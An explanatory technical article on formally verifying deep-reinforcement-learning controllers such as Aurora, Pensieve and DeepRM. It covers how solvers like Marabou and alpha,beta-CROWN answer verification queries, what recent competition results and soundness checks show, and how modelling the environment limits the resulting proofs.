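# Formal verification of systems controlled by deep reinforcement learning: methods, guarantees and limits

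## Learned controllers in computer systems and the question formal verification asks

Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with the help of a program, that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Engineers developed it for hardware and handwritten software. Since 2019 researchers have also applied it to neural networks trained by trial and error to control how fast a computer sends data, which video quality a player requests or which waiting job a cluster runs next.

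Such networks replace rules that experts wrote by hand, and in published comparisons they often match or beat those rules. But nobody can tell from a network's weights why it produces one output and not another. *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems* (Kazak, Barrett and colleagues, 2019) points out that the reviews, refactoring and modular design programmers use to catch mistakes in ordinary code do not carry over to neural networks. It proposes specifying exactly what the network must or must not do, then having a solver check whether any input leads to a violation.

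### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards. At each discrete time step *t*, it observes a state *sₜ*, takes an action *aₜ* and receives a reward *rₜ*, a number that scores the result. Training searches for a policy, a mapping from states to actions, that maximizes the expected value of the sum Σ γᵗ*rₜ*. The discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, sets the weight of later rewards, so that with γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts.

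In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network represents the policy. It receives the state as a list of numbers. Each neuron in the hidden layers computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple function to the result, very often ReLU(*x*) = max(0, *x*), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer outputs the action. Training adjusts the weights, which stay the same once training ends. The resulting controller is a fixed function from states to actions, so one can prove theorems about it.

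### Three controllers

Verification studies repeatedly use the same few systems. One of them handles congestion control, which means choosing how fast to send data over a network of unknown capacity. Sending too fast fills queues along the way, so packets are delayed or lost, and sending too slowly wastes the link. In *Internet Congestion Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2018) trained a controller called Custard for this task. It sets the sending rate at the start of each short period, called a monitor interval, and the sender uses the returning acknowledgements to measure the results. Custard's state is a history of ten intervals, with six figures for each: the sending rate, the rate at which data arrived, the share of packets lost, the average latency (the delay packets experience), the trend in latency, and the reward. In the simplest version of the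 reward, an extra megabit per second counted as much as a one-millisecond reduction in latency or a reduction in loss of one percentage point. For most of the evaluation, Jay and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0, so training considered only the next reward.

Aurora, which the same team published in 2019, uses only three figures per interval. The latency ratio divides the current latency by the lowest latency seen so far. The sending ratio divides packets sent by packets that arrived, so 1 means no loss and 2 means that half the packets were lost. The latency gradient indicates whether latency is rising or falling. A history of ten intervals gives 30 inputs. The single output *a* is positive to raise the sending rate, negative to lower it and zero to leave it unchanged. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues give the update rule in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and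 Networking* (2026). The new rate is the old rate multiplied by (1 + α*a*) when *a* is zero or more, and the old rate divided by (1 − α*a*) when *a* is negative. The constant α damps changes in the rate. Custard used α = 0.01, so an output of 1 raised the rate by one per cent.

Aurora was competitive with hand-designed protocols. On an emulated link whose capacity jumped to a new random value every five seconds, Jay and colleagues measured throughput close to that of the protocol BBR with clearly lower latency, and 4.2% more throughput than Copa with 16% more latency. Researchers still use Aurora as a baseline. *Fair-Aurora* (2026) reports that it used 93% of a varying link's capacity, nearly 30 percentage points more than CUBIC, a standard handwritten scheme. The size of that lead depends on the link, because CUBIC also reached high throughput in the 2019 experiments, where its weakness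 was latency.

Pensieve chooses the bitrate for each chunk of a streamed video, typically about four seconds long. Too high a bitrate can empty the playback buffer and freeze the picture, while too low a bitrate makes the image needlessly poor. Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh (2017), in *Neural adaptive video streaming with pensieve*, attributed the shortcomings of earlier schemes to fixed rules based on simplified or inaccurate models of the network. Pensieve's 25 inputs are the bitrate of the last chunk, the throughput and download time of each of the last eight chunks, the seconds of video in the buffer, the number of chunks left, and six entries describing the options for the next chunk. Its neural network scores six bitrates, from 300 to 4,300 kilobits per second, and the version that verifiers study picks the one with the highest score. The reward favours high bitrates and penalises freezes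 and abrupt changes of quality. Mao and colleagues reported an average quality of experience 12–25% better than that of the best existing scheme.

Mao, Alizadeh and colleagues introduced the job scheduler DeepRM in *Resource Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning* and found it comparable to the best heuristics of the time. Its state records how much of each resource (such as processor time or memory) is in use, how much each job in a fixed-length queue needs and for how long, and how many more jobs are waiting behind the queue. Its output is either one job from the queue to start now or an instruction to wait.

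### What testing leaves open

A test can try the controller on only finitely many states. Aurora's state consists of 30 real numbers, so even a narrow band of network conditions contains infinitely many states. Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021) therefore point out in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* that tests in simulated or live networks can expose flaws but cannot establish that there are none. A passed test is weak evidence even about neighbouring states, because slight changes to a neural network's input can produce severe errors.

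This worry is greater because controllers usually meet conditions in service that they did not meet in training. Standard machine learning guarantees assume that training and operating data come from the same distribution, and they address the risk that a finite sample missed something. Eliyahu and colleagues argued that computer systems face a harder problem. Developers train a congestion controller on synthetic networks and then expect it to work on the Internet, which is a different Markov decision process because the probabilities of moving from one state to another have changed. The standard guarantees then no longer apply. Training on the live network does not remove the difficulty, since routes change and new traffic appears.

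For example, Jay and colleagues trained Custard on just four simulated links, with latencies of 16 or 64 milliseconds, and then tested it on an emulated network. Throughput fell sharply on links with a base latency between 40 and 80 milliseconds, even though the training had included 64-millisecond links, because the controller lowered its rate in response to two to three milliseconds of noise in the emulated latency. The simulator had no such noise, and there the same controller came close to full capacity on a 64-millisecond link, so more simulator tests would have kept giving good results. The training also didn't include competition between senders, and when two Custard senders shared a link, one took a growing share of it.

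Yet the same controller did well on links far slower than any it had trained on, and with buffers a hundredth of the training size. Distance from the training conditions was therefore a poor predictor of where it would fail. In their 2019 work on Aurora, Jay and colleagues wrote that guarantees about behaviour outside the training domain would be valuable for practical adoption.

### The verification query

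A verification query has three parts: a network *N*, a condition *P* on its input and a condition *Q* on its output. The question is whether there is an input *x* for which *P*(*x*) and *Q*(*N*(*x*)) both hold. Usually *P* describes a situation and *Q* describes unwanted behaviour in that situation. UNSAT then means that no such input exists, so the desired property holds. SAT means that one does exist, and the solver returns it as a counterexample.

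Eliyahu and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network of two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and one output. To check whether the output is always positive, *P* places no restriction on the input and *Q* is "the output is zero or less". For the input (1, 1), the first hidden layer computes ReLU(1 + 2 + 1) = 4 and ReLU(−5 + 1 + 2) = 0, the second computes 0 and 9, and the output is −18. This satisfies *Q*, so the answer is SAT and (1, 1) is a counterexample.

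A query about Aurora has the same form. Let *P* be the condition that in all ten intervals the latency ratio lies between 1.00 and 1.01, the latency gradient lies between −0.01 and 0.01, and the sending ratio is at least 2. This describes a link with a very small buffer that is losing at least half its packets. Let *Q* be the condition that the output is zero or more. UNSAT would prove that Aurora slows down in all of the infinitely many states that satisfy *P*. SAT would come with 30 input values for which Aurora keeps or raises its rate. Most of this work uses Marabou, a solver built for queries about neural networks.

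Each change of rate affects the measurements that arrive next, so properties of a running system concern sequences of states rather than single decisions. These properties come in two kinds. A safety property requires that a bad state is never reached. For example, the sender must never hold or raise its rate when its recent history shows heavy loss. A liveness property requires that a good state is eventually reached, such as the sender speeding up at some point if network conditions stay excellent. A finite run that ends in a bad state refutes a safety property, but only an infinite run that never reaches the good state refutes a liveness property. A sender that has failed to speed up for an hour might still do so a minute later, so a log of that hour cannot refute the liveness property. Kazak and colleagues and Eliyahu and colleagues therefore look for a loop, which is a run that returns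 to an earlier state without passing through a good one and can therefore repeat forever.

A verification method is sound if it never declares a false property proved. If a sound solver returns UNSAT for the heavy-loss query, no history within the stated ranges leads this network to hold or raise its rate. A method is complete if it always reaches an answer, given enough time. A search for a sender that fails to slow down is incomplete if it covers only runs of at most ten steps, because when it finds no violation, a longer run could still contain one.

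### Why computer systems are a favourable case

Verification of neural networks scales badly. Eliyahu and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the available methods could handle at most tens of thousands of neurons, examined one decision at a time, and mostly proved local properties, such as that tiny changes to a particular input barely change the output. They thought controllers in computer systems could escape some of these limits because human experts choose the inputs. An image classifier needs a large network to extract useful information from raw pixels, while Aurora needs only a small one because it receives latency and loss figures that engineers already know to be informative. Their survey of 13 learned systems counted 48 neurons for Aurora, 384 for Pensieve and 20 for DeepRM, and the largest fixed figure was about 1,500.

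Meaningful inputs also make it possible to write a specification. "Latency near its minimum and no loss" translates directly into bounds on Aurora's 30 inputs, whereas nobody can write bounds on pixels that pick out all pictures of a pedestrian. Because the inputs are a history of measurements, each new state is the previous one with the oldest measurements dropped and a new set added, which leaves the solver far fewer sequences to consider. Zangooei and colleagues add that controllers tend to have few possible actions, six in Pensieve's case, because each additional action increases the training needed.

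The argument fits some systems better than others. DeepRM's network is tiny but has many inputs, because it encodes the system's state as an image. By the formula that Eliyahu and colleagues give for the size of this state, two resources and a queue of five jobs already make 2,400 entries before the backlog is added. Kazak and colleagues remarked that some of these entries seem to have no bearing on the decision and serve only to visualise the system. Even a small network can be hard to verify when the property concerns several decisions in a row, because the solver has to handle one copy of the network per decision. For Aurora over ten steps, this means 480 neurons, and the worst-case effort grows exponentially with that total. Some networks have also grown since the 2021 survey. The version of Aurora that Zangooei and colleagues analysed has layers of 128 neurons.

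### From Verily to diffRL

In August 2019, Kazak and colleagues presented Verily at a networking workshop as the first formal verification framework for deep reinforcement learning that they knew of. They applied it to Pensieve, DeepRM and Custard, which one of them, Michael Schapira, had helped to build. The properties they tested involved only the shortest possible runs, so in practice each concerned a single decision. Two years later, at the SIGCOMM conference, Eliyahu and colleagues published whiRL, which searches runs of several steps. They tried it on Aurora, Pensieve and DeepRM, with mixed verdicts on all three. It was good at finding violations but poor at ruling them out. In *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) conceded that the first whiRL could prove properties of practical significance only under very strong assumptions,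 such as every run ending within a handful of steps. Their whiRL 2.0, presented at the FMCAD conference the same year, added proof methods for runs of any length. In the most recent work, from June 2026, Zangooei and colleagues at Waterloo and Hannover objected that earlier tools checked only a few situations that an expert had picked beforehand. Their framework, diffRL, checks properties of one decision at a time by comparing the controller's outputs for two related inputs across a whole range of states. They applied it to Pensieve, Aurora and a controller that allocates wireless capacity.

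## How a solver answers a question about one decision of the network

Verily and whiRL both turn their questions into verification queries and pass them to Marabou. A proof about a controller can therefore be no better than the solver's work on such a query. The toy network of Eliyahu and colleagues is small enough to show all of that work. With *x*₁ and *x*₂ as inputs, *a* and *b* as the first hidden layer, *c* and *d* as the second and *y* as the output, it computes:

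- *a* = ReLU(*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ + 1)
- *b* = ReLU(−5*x*₁ + *x*₂ + 2)
- *c* = ReLU(−2*a* + *b* + 1)
- *d* = ReLU(3*a* + *b* − 3)
- *y* = *c* − 2*d*

Eliyahu and colleagues restrict both inputs to the range from −1 to 1 and ask whether *y* stays below 10. They use the question only to show how to write a query, without answering it. The short calculations below are not theirs but can be checked by hand.

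### Two cases for each neuron

Everything in this network except ReLU is a weighted sum, which a linear equation describes exactly. ReLU follows one of two linear rules at each neuron, which is either off (weighted sum zero or less, output 0) or on (weighted sum zero or more, output equal to the sum). Once the solver assumes a case for every neuron, the network becomes a single linear formula. With *a* and *d* on and *b* and *c* off, for instance, *y* = −6*x*₁ − 12*x*₂, which again gives −18 for the input (1, 1). Linear programming, a standard method for systems of linear inequalities, then determines whether any input fits the assumed cases and satisfies *P* and *Q*.

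A network with *n* ReLUs has at most 2ⁿ combinations of cases, and linear programming can check each one. The problem is therefore decidable, meaning that a program can always settle it in finite time. Kazak and colleagues point out that verification of handwritten code often has no such guarantee. The difficulty is that the number of combinations grows from 16 for the toy network to about 281 trillion for Aurora's 48 neurons. A computer that checked a million per second would need nearly nine years. Practical solvers differ mainly in how they avoid checking most of the combinations.

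The method that takes the least computation is to calculate bounds on the values in the network. The input ranges determine bounds on the weighted sums in the first layer, which determine bounds on that layer's outputs, and so on through the network.

| Neuron | Range of weighted sum | Range of output |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | −2 to 4 | 0 to 4 |
| *b* | −4 to 8 | 0 to 8 |
| *c* | −7 to 9 | 0 to 9 |
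| *d* | −3 to 17 | 0 to 17 |

All four sums can be negative or positive, so these bounds leave all four neurons undecided. A smaller region leaves fewer undecided. If both inputs lie between 0.8 and 1, for example, *a* and *d* are always on, *b* and *c* are always off, and the solver has no cases left to try. This is why it is much easier to prove that tiny changes to one input do no harm than to prove a rule for a wide range of network conditions.

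### How Reluplex and Marabou search

Katz, Barrett and colleagues published the solver Reluplex in 2017, and an overlapping group published Marabou in 2019. Both are SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, which combine a search through cases with a specialised procedure for the arithmetic. Reluplex is named after ReLU and the simplex algorithm, a method of linear programming. It gives each neuron two variables, one for the weighted sum and one for the output. It first looks for values that satisfy all the linear constraints, ignoring the link between the two variables. This might give *c* a weighted sum of 4 and an output of 6, which is impossible because a ReLU would output 4. The solver repairs the pair by changing one of the values, restores any linear constraints this breaks, and moves on to the next faulty pair. If every pair agrees and all the linear constraints hold, the input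 values are a counterexample.

Repairs can cycle, so when the solver has repaired the same neuron too often, it splits on that neuron by searching once with the neuron off and once with it on. Each assumption narrows the bounds on other neurons and may fix them as on or off without further splits. If the linear constraints have no solution under the current assumptions, the solver abandons that branch and every combination below it. It returns UNSAT once it has abandoned all branches. Marabou uses the same scheme but also accepts other piecewise-linear functions, such as the maximum of several values, and does more to tighten the bounds.

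For the property "*y* is always below 10", *Q* is the condition *y* ≥ 10. The table is enough to answer this question, because *c* is at most 9 and *d* is at least 0, so *y* is at most 9 and the solver returns UNSAT without splitting. Eliyahu and colleagues ask about three consecutive steps, and the bound also answers that version because it holds for every input in the range.

"*y* is always below 5" is also true, but the table cannot show it, because interval bounds treat *c* = 9 and *d* = 0 as compatible. In fact *c* reaches 9 only when *b* is 8, and then *d* is at least 5. Splitting on *c* recovers the connection. If *c* is off, *y* = −2*d*, which is at most 0. If *c* is on, it equals −2*a* + *b* + 1. The value of *d* is at least 0 and also at least 3*a* + *b* − 3, and adding these two inequalities gives 2*d* ≥ 3*a* + *b* − 3. It follows that

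*y* = −2*a* + *b* + 1 − 2*d* ≤ 4 − 5*a* ≤ 4.

Neither case reaches 5, so the solver needs only one split instead of checking 16 combinations. The choice of neuron matters because a solver that split on *b* first would still have to split on *c*.

A solver that also propagates bounds backwards from *Q* can avoid even this split. If *y* is at least 5, then *c* is at least 5, which requires *b* to be at least 4 and *d* at least 1. Then *c* must be at least 7, which raises the lower bounds of *b* to 6 and *d* to 3. These would require *c* to be at least 11, which is impossible because its maximum is 9.

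The claim "*y* is always below 3" is false. The output *y* reaches the bound of 4 when *a* = 0 and *b* = 3, and the input (−0.4, −1) produces these values, with *c* = 4 and *d* = 0. The solver returns SAT with this input or another that violates the claim. Random testing would also have found a violation quickly, because more than 6% of the input square gives an output of 3 or more.

### Why no solver is fast on every network

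Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Running the network once is enough to check a proposed counterexample, but finding one is as hard as solving any problem whose solutions are quick to check. A method that was fast on every network would also lead to fast methods for thousands of scheduling, routing and logic problems that have no known fast method.

The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "*x*₁ or not *x*₂ or *x*₃". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the neuron ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁ − *x*₃) outputs 1 when this clause is false and 0 when it is true. The sum of all such neurons is zero exactly when every clause is true. Two more neurons per variable can rule out fractional inputs, because ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(2*x* − 1) is zero between 0 and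 1 only at the two ends. A method that can verify the resulting network can therefore solve the puzzle.

Edoardo Manino turned this kind of translation into a test for solvers. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report how tools performed on 100 of his networks, built from puzzles with up to 100 variables and 500 clauses. Half the puzzles have a solution. Four tools answered all 100 correctly, taking less than two minutes per network on average. The worst case is still exponential, but it doesn't reliably predict how long a particular network will take. Two other tools found all 50 solutions but proved none of the other 50 puzzles unsolvable. UNSAT, the answer needed for a guarantee, is usually harder to reach because the solver has to exclude every case.

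### Mixed-integer programming and bound propagation

One alternative to Reluplex hands the cases to a general-purpose optimiser such as Gurobi. Mixed-integer programming allows linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose that a neuron's weighted sum *z* lies between a negative bound *l* and a positive bound *u*. Then a variable δ that is either 0 or 1, together with the constraints

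*r* ≥ 0, *r* ≥ *z*, *r* ≤ *u*δ, *r* ≤ *z* − *l*(1 − δ)

forces *r* to equal ReLU(*z*). The optimiser first lets δ take any value from 0 to 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program with an overly generous maximum. For the toy network this maximum is 99/16, or about 6.19. That is better than 9 but not good enough for "below 5", so the optimiser fixes δ for neuron *c* at 0 and then at 1, and obtains maxima of 0 and 4. Because *l* and *u* appear in the constraints, tighter bounds at the start also give a tighter first estimate.

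The strongest current tool, α,β-CROWN, avoids most of the linear programming. It encloses each undecided ReLU between two straight lines and combines the lines backwards through the network until simple arithmetic gives a bound on the output. For neuron *d*, the lower line can be *s*(3*a* + *b* − 3) with any slope *s* between 0 and 1. In the toy network, a slope of 0 gives an upper bound of 9 for *y*, a slope of 1 gives 10.5, and a slope of 9/32 gives 6.19, which matches the linear program's bound. The α in the name refers to optimising these slopes, and the β to the method that incorporates a split's assumptions into the bounds.

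When the bound is still too loose, α,β-CROWN splits the problem into branches and computes new bounds for each one, a method called branch and bound. It is faster than Reluplex because the calculation for each branch is simple and runs on a graphics processor, so it can process many more branches. For smaller networks, it also falls back on mixed-integer programming.

Tools now combine these families of methods. NeuralSAT, an SMT-style tool, uses approximate bounds inside a case search and records why a branch failed so that it can skip branches that would fail for the same reason. PyRAT, CORA, NNV and nnenum start with a geometric shape containing all possible inputs, compute a shape containing the network's outputs, and check whether that shape touches the forbidden region. If the output shape is too large to settle the question, they split the inputs or the neurons and try again.

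### Tanh and products of inputs

The original Aurora used the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, instead of ReLU. The 2019 version of Marabou worked by splitting activation functions into linear cases, but tanh is a smooth curve that no finite set of linear cases describes. Eliyahu and colleagues replaced tanh with ReLU, retrained the network and obtained similar rewards. Their results apply to the retrained controller rather than the original.

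Products of inputs caused the same kind of problem. Pensieve observes the throughput and download time of past chunks, and the product of the two is the chunk's size. Without this constraint, a solver may return an impossible counterexample, such as a tiny chunk that arrives slowly at high throughput. But Marabou accepted only linear constraints on inputs and outputs, and a product of two unknowns is not linear. It becomes linear if one factor is constant, so Eliyahu and colleagues fixed one of the two quantities in each query, which narrowed the set of situations the query covered.

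Later tools enclose a curve between straight lines, as they do with ReLU, and split it into shorter pieces that the lines fit more closely. Marabou 2.0, presented in 2024, accepts sigmoid functions and products of two variables. It can therefore handle tanh too, since tanh(*x*) = 2σ(2*x*) − 1, where σ is the sigmoid. α,β-CROWN handles tanh, sigmoid, trigonometric functions and transformers, and PyRAT handles sigmoid, softmax and rounding down to whole numbers, according to the developers' descriptions in Ladner and colleagues.

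A solver can support a function and still perform poorly on it. On a competition benchmark that checks power-grid predictions against constraints involving sines, cosines and squares, α,β-CROWN answered 68 of the 69 queries and PyRAT answered 40. The solver also loses its completeness on smooth functions. Each cut narrows the gap between the curve and the lines that bound it but never closes it, so if the true maximum lies exactly at the threshold, the search may never end.

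### How large a network solvers can handle

The best public evidence comes from the annual competition VNN-COMP, in which organisers run every tool on the same queries and on rented machines of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists eight participating teams. In 2026 there were 13 tools. In that year's main track, α,β-CROWN answered 3,164 of 3,373 queries correctly (94%), and PyRAT, in third place, answered 79% correctly. The table gives their results on seven of the benchmarks, along with each benchmark's average time limit per query.

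| Benchmark | Task of the networks | Parameters | Time limit | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | stable control of a quadrotor | 275 | 27 s | 100% | 10.0% |
| ACAS Xu | collision warnings for aircraft | 13,000 | 116 s | 100% | 100% |
| ViT | image classification (transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 61.5% | 35.0% |
| ml4acopf | power-grid predictions | 4,000–680,000 | 600 s | 98.6% | 58.0% |
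| NN4Sys | database lookups, video bitrates | 33,000–37 million | 111 s | 100% | 84.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | image classification | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 80.0% | 59.5% |
| VGGNet16 | image classification | 138 million | 20 min | 100% | 83.3% |

The progress since Reluplex is clearest on ACAS Xu, whose 45 networks each have 300 ReLUs, about six times as many as Aurora. The original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some queries never finished. In 2026, three tools answered each of the 186 queries within 116 seconds, and α,β-CROWN needed about two seconds for many of them. Part of the gain comes from hardware, since the winning tools ran on a graphics processor and 32 CPU cores, while Eliyahu and colleagues used a single thread.

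The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a query is. PyRAT solved most of the VGGNet16 queries, on a network with 138 million parameters, but only 8 of the 80 queries on a quadrotor network with 275 parameters. The VGGNet16 queries were easier because they allow only slight changes to the pixels of a given photograph, in some cases to a single pixel, so bounds decide many neurons at once. The quadrotor queries cover whole rings of states around the point where the aircraft should settle. Questions about Aurora or Pensieve are closer to the quadrotor queries.

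SuperSimple, a deliberately simple tool that never splits, gives an idea of how much splitting contributes. It searches for a counterexample by following the network's gradients, then computes bounds once. On malware classifiers, it proved 120 of the 121 properties that the best tool could prove. On ACAS Xu, where the queries cover wide input ranges, it proved 54 of 139.

Even ACAS Xu is easier for solvers than Aurora in one respect. It has five inputs, so a tool can split the input region into small boxes and bound each box separately. Aurora has 30 inputs, and halving every range once would produce over a billion boxes. The percentages also depend on which queries were selected. The CIFAR-100 set leaves out images that simple bounds can verify, so the 80% figure understates the solvers' performance. Marabou, the solver behind most of the work on controllers, did not compete in 2026, so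 none of these figures measure it.

The best tools can usually answer a question about a single decision by a controller the size of Aurora or Pensieve, but they may not be able to answer one about many consecutive decisions.

### Whether to believe an UNSAT answer

Anyone can check a SAT answer by running the network on the counterexample. An UNSAT answer comes with no counterexample to run, so the user has to trust the solver, a large program that may contain bugs and that usually rounds its calculations, although the underlying theory assumes exact arithmetic.

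It is hard to test a solver for false proofs because nobody knows the right answers to hard queries. SoundnessBench, a benchmark from the α,β-CROWN team, addresses this by using networks with planted counterexamples that ordinary search methods struggle to find. A tool that reports UNSAT for such a query is wrong. Of the 60 queries in the 2026 edition, α,β-CROWN answered 59 correctly and one incorrectly. NeuralSAT answered 27 correctly and eight incorrectly. Vibecheck, which came second overall, answered 53 correctly and left seven unresolved.

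Ladner and colleagues counted at least one incorrect result for eight of the 13 tools in the main track. They counted both false proofs and invalid or missing counterexamples. The latter are much less dangerous because running the network reveals them. The highest total, 955 for a new tool called Agate, includes many invalid counterexamples caused by a late bug in the code that processes them.

False proofs, however, can easily go unnoticed, because the organisers penalise an UNSAT answer only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. A low penalty count is therefore weak evidence of soundness. On the transformer benchmark ViT, a tool called ACT reported UNSAT for all 200 queries, while α,β-CROWN did so for 123. ACT may have a better method for transformers, or it may have a bug. The scores don't show which, because the benchmark's designers removed the queries with easily found counterexamples,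 and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools. ACT did give ten incorrect results on other benchmarks. SobolBox, whose author describes its UNSAT answers as unsound because they rely on sampling, received credit for 204 of them and only two penalties.

Two researchers at Stony Brook University built the solver Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, and the organisers recorded no incorrect result for it. That is impressive, but a check that does not depend on the solver's code is more valuable when AI helps write that code.

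In principle, a solver can record its reasoning as a certificate, and a much smaller program can then check each step. The certificate for "*y* is always below 5" would state the split on *c* and give a reason why neither branch allows *y* ≥ 5. For the branch with *c* on, three multipliers are enough: 1 for *d* ≥ 0, 1 for *d* ≥ 3*a* + *b* − 3 and 5 for *a* ≥ 0. Adding the multiplied inequalities to the equation for *y* gives *y* ≤ 4, which contradicts *y* ≥ 5. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a system of linear constraints has no solution. The checker only has to multiply and add, which it can do exactly, without search or linear programming.

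Isac, Barrett and colleagues extended Marabou in 2022 to produce certificates based on this lemma, but the practice has not become standard. The competition does not require proofs, and Ladner and colleagues describe making them compulsory as a longer-term goal. Users of a solver without certificates can still run a second solver built on a different method. If the two agree, the answer is less likely to be the result of a programming error in one of them.

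A certificate proves that a set of equations has no solution, but someone must still check that the equations match the network file and the intended property. A mismatch is a practical risk. The competition's first query format lacked a well-defined syntax, so every team wrote its own parser, and the tools differed subtly in what they accepted. Version 2.0, released in 2026, includes a formal grammar and parsers for several programming languages.

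## How the environment's response is modelled

Each decision changes what the controller observes next. Verifying a property that spans several decisions therefore requires a model of how the computer network, video player or cluster responds. The solver cannot derive this model from the neural network, so the user has to write it, and any proof covers only systems that behave as the model describes.

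### The four parts of a model

whiRL uses model checking, a technique that represents a system as a set of states with possible steps between them and searches for forbidden sequences. Eliyahu and colleagues ask the user for four things:

- The state space *S* contains every input the controller could receive. The user defines it by giving a lower and an upper bound for each input.
- The initial states *I* are the states in which a run can begin.
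- The transition relation *T*(*x*, *x*′) is a condition that is true when state *x*′ can follow state *x*.
- The property identifies the bad states (for safety) or the good states (for liveness).

Kazak and colleagues wrote *E*(*x*) for the set of states that can follow state *x*, which carries the same information as the transition relation *T*. This set usually has many members because the controller's action does not fully determine the next state. *T* contains no probabilities, so an environment reaction that occurs once a year counts as much as one that occurs every second.

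Eliyahu and colleagues place their toy network in an imaginary environment to show what *T* looks like. When the output *y* is positive, the environment raises both inputs by at most ½, and otherwise it lowers them by at most ½, always staying between −1 and 1. *T* then consists of two rules:

- If *y* > 0, then *x*₁ ≤ *x*₁′ ≤ *x*₁ + ½ and *x*₂ ≤ *x*₂′ ≤ *x*₂ + ½.
- If *y* ≤ 0, then *x*₁ − ½ ≤ *x*₁′ ≤ *x*₁ and *x*₂ − ½ ≤ *x*₂′ ≤ *x*₂.

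For the input (1, 1) the output is −18, so the next state can be any point where both inputs are between ½ and 1. The rules use only linear inequalities joined by "if" and "and", which is the kind of constraint Marabou accepted at the time.

*T* is easy to get wrong. The formula printed in the whiRL paper compares *x*₁ with *x*₂, the two inputs of the same step, when it should compare each input with its own value one step later. No result in the paper depends on this formula, but a solver would accept it because it is a well-formed set of constraints, and the solver's result would then apply to a different problem from the one intended.

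### Aurora's sliding history

Number the ten monitor intervals in Aurora's state from 1 (the oldest) to 10 (the newest), and let *gᵢ* be the latency gradient, *rᵢ* the latency ratio and *pᵢ* the sending ratio in interval *i*. When a new interval ends, each history shifts by one place, so *T* contains the equations

*gᵢ*′ = *gᵢ*₊₁, *rᵢ*′ = *rᵢ*₊₁ and *pᵢ*′ = *pᵢ*₊₁ for *i* = 1, …, 9.

These 27 equations determine 27 of the 30 numbers in the next state. The environment supplies the other three, which can take any values within the bounds of *S*. A run of ten states then has 57 free numbers instead of 300, with 30 for the first state and three for each of the other nine.

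Eliyahu and colleagues add that the controller's output determines the sending rate stored in the newest entry, but the 30 inputs they list do not include a sending rate, and the sending ratio can equal 1 at any sending rate. So *T*, as published, does not connect Aurora's latest action with its next measurements. Custard's state does include the sending rate, so in the 2019 model a Custard state can repeat only if the output leaves the rate unchanged.

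Eliyahu and colleagues set *I* to all of *S*, because a congestion controller must work from any starting point, such as the moment after a route change. This choice makes *T* irrelevant to Aurora's safety property, since any bad state in *S* is also an initial state and so forms a violating run of length one. Only the liveness properties, which concern runs that return to an earlier state, depend on *T*.

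### Pensieve and DeepRM

In the model, Pensieve's choice of bitrate affects its next state. *T* requires the two histories to shift by one place, the number of remaining chunks to fall by one, the "last bitrate" input to equal the bitrate just chosen, and the size of the last chunk to match that choice. A run begins after one chunk has arrived, at the default (second-lowest) bitrate, with all older entries in the histories set to zero. Because the number of remaining chunks falls at every step, no state can occur twice, so Eliyahu and colleagues asked whether Pensieve reaches a good state within a stated number of steps instead of searching for loops.

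None of these conditions updates the playback buffer. While a chunk takes *d* seconds to download, a real player plays up to *d* seconds of video, and the chunk then adds four seconds to the buffer. A buffer of *b* seconds therefore becomes max(*b* − *d*, 0) + 4, a rule that Marabou could have handled. Without this rule, the modelled buffer can stay at four seconds even if every chunk arrives in one second, whereas a real buffer would grow by three seconds per chunk until it was full. The omission does no harm on very slow networks, because if every download takes longer than four seconds, a real buffer that starts at four seconds returns to exactly four after each chunk.

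Under DeepRM's *T*, if the controller starts a job, the job leaves the queue and the resources it needs count as occupied. If the controller waits, only the use of resources changes. The published rule leaves out new jobs, which can arrive in a real cluster while the controller waits. This omission did not affect the 2021 results, because each of the four DeepRM properties concerns a single state.

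### Models that allow too much or too little

Nobody can write down exactly how the Internet will react to a change of sending rate. When an exact transition relation *T* is too complex, Eliyahu and colleagues use an over-approximation, which is true for every step that can really happen but may also be true for steps that cannot. Every real run is then also a run of the model, so if the model contains no violation, neither does the real system. However, the solver may return a spurious counterexample, a run that the model allows but the real system could never produce.

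Suppose a sender is the only user of a 10 megabit-per-second link and cuts its rate from 20 megabits per second to 5. Once the queue has drained, the losses stop and the sending ratio returns to 1. Aurora's *T* still allows a ratio of 2 after this cut and after every later one. A solver could therefore return a run in which the sender slows almost to a halt and keeps losing half its packets. An engineer who retrained the controller because of this run would be fixing a problem that cannot occur on this link.

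The opposite mistake is to leave out something that does happen. *Verification and Attack Synthesis for Network Protocols* (2025) criticises earlier formal work on congestion control for assuming that the network never duplicates messages and never reorders or loses acknowledgements. In a model without lost acknowledgements, a sender that stays below the link's capacity might always measure a sending ratio of 1, and a solver might prove that it never slows down. On a real path, some acknowledgements are lost. The sender then counts the packets they acknowledged as lost, measures a ratio of perhaps 1.1 and may cut its rate, so the proof does not apply to this path even though it is correct for the model.

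The model of DeepRM leaves out new job arrivals, which could also make a longer proof misleading. With a fixed queue, a solver might prove that a large job always starts eventually, because the small jobs competing with it run out. In a busy cluster, new small jobs could keep taking the free resources, so the large job might never start.

A model *T* that allows too much behaviour is much easier to notice than one that allows too little, because an engineer can replay a counterexample in a simulator and see whether it makes sense. If *T* leaves out the behaviour that causes a violation, the solver returns UNSAT and produces no counterexample to check.

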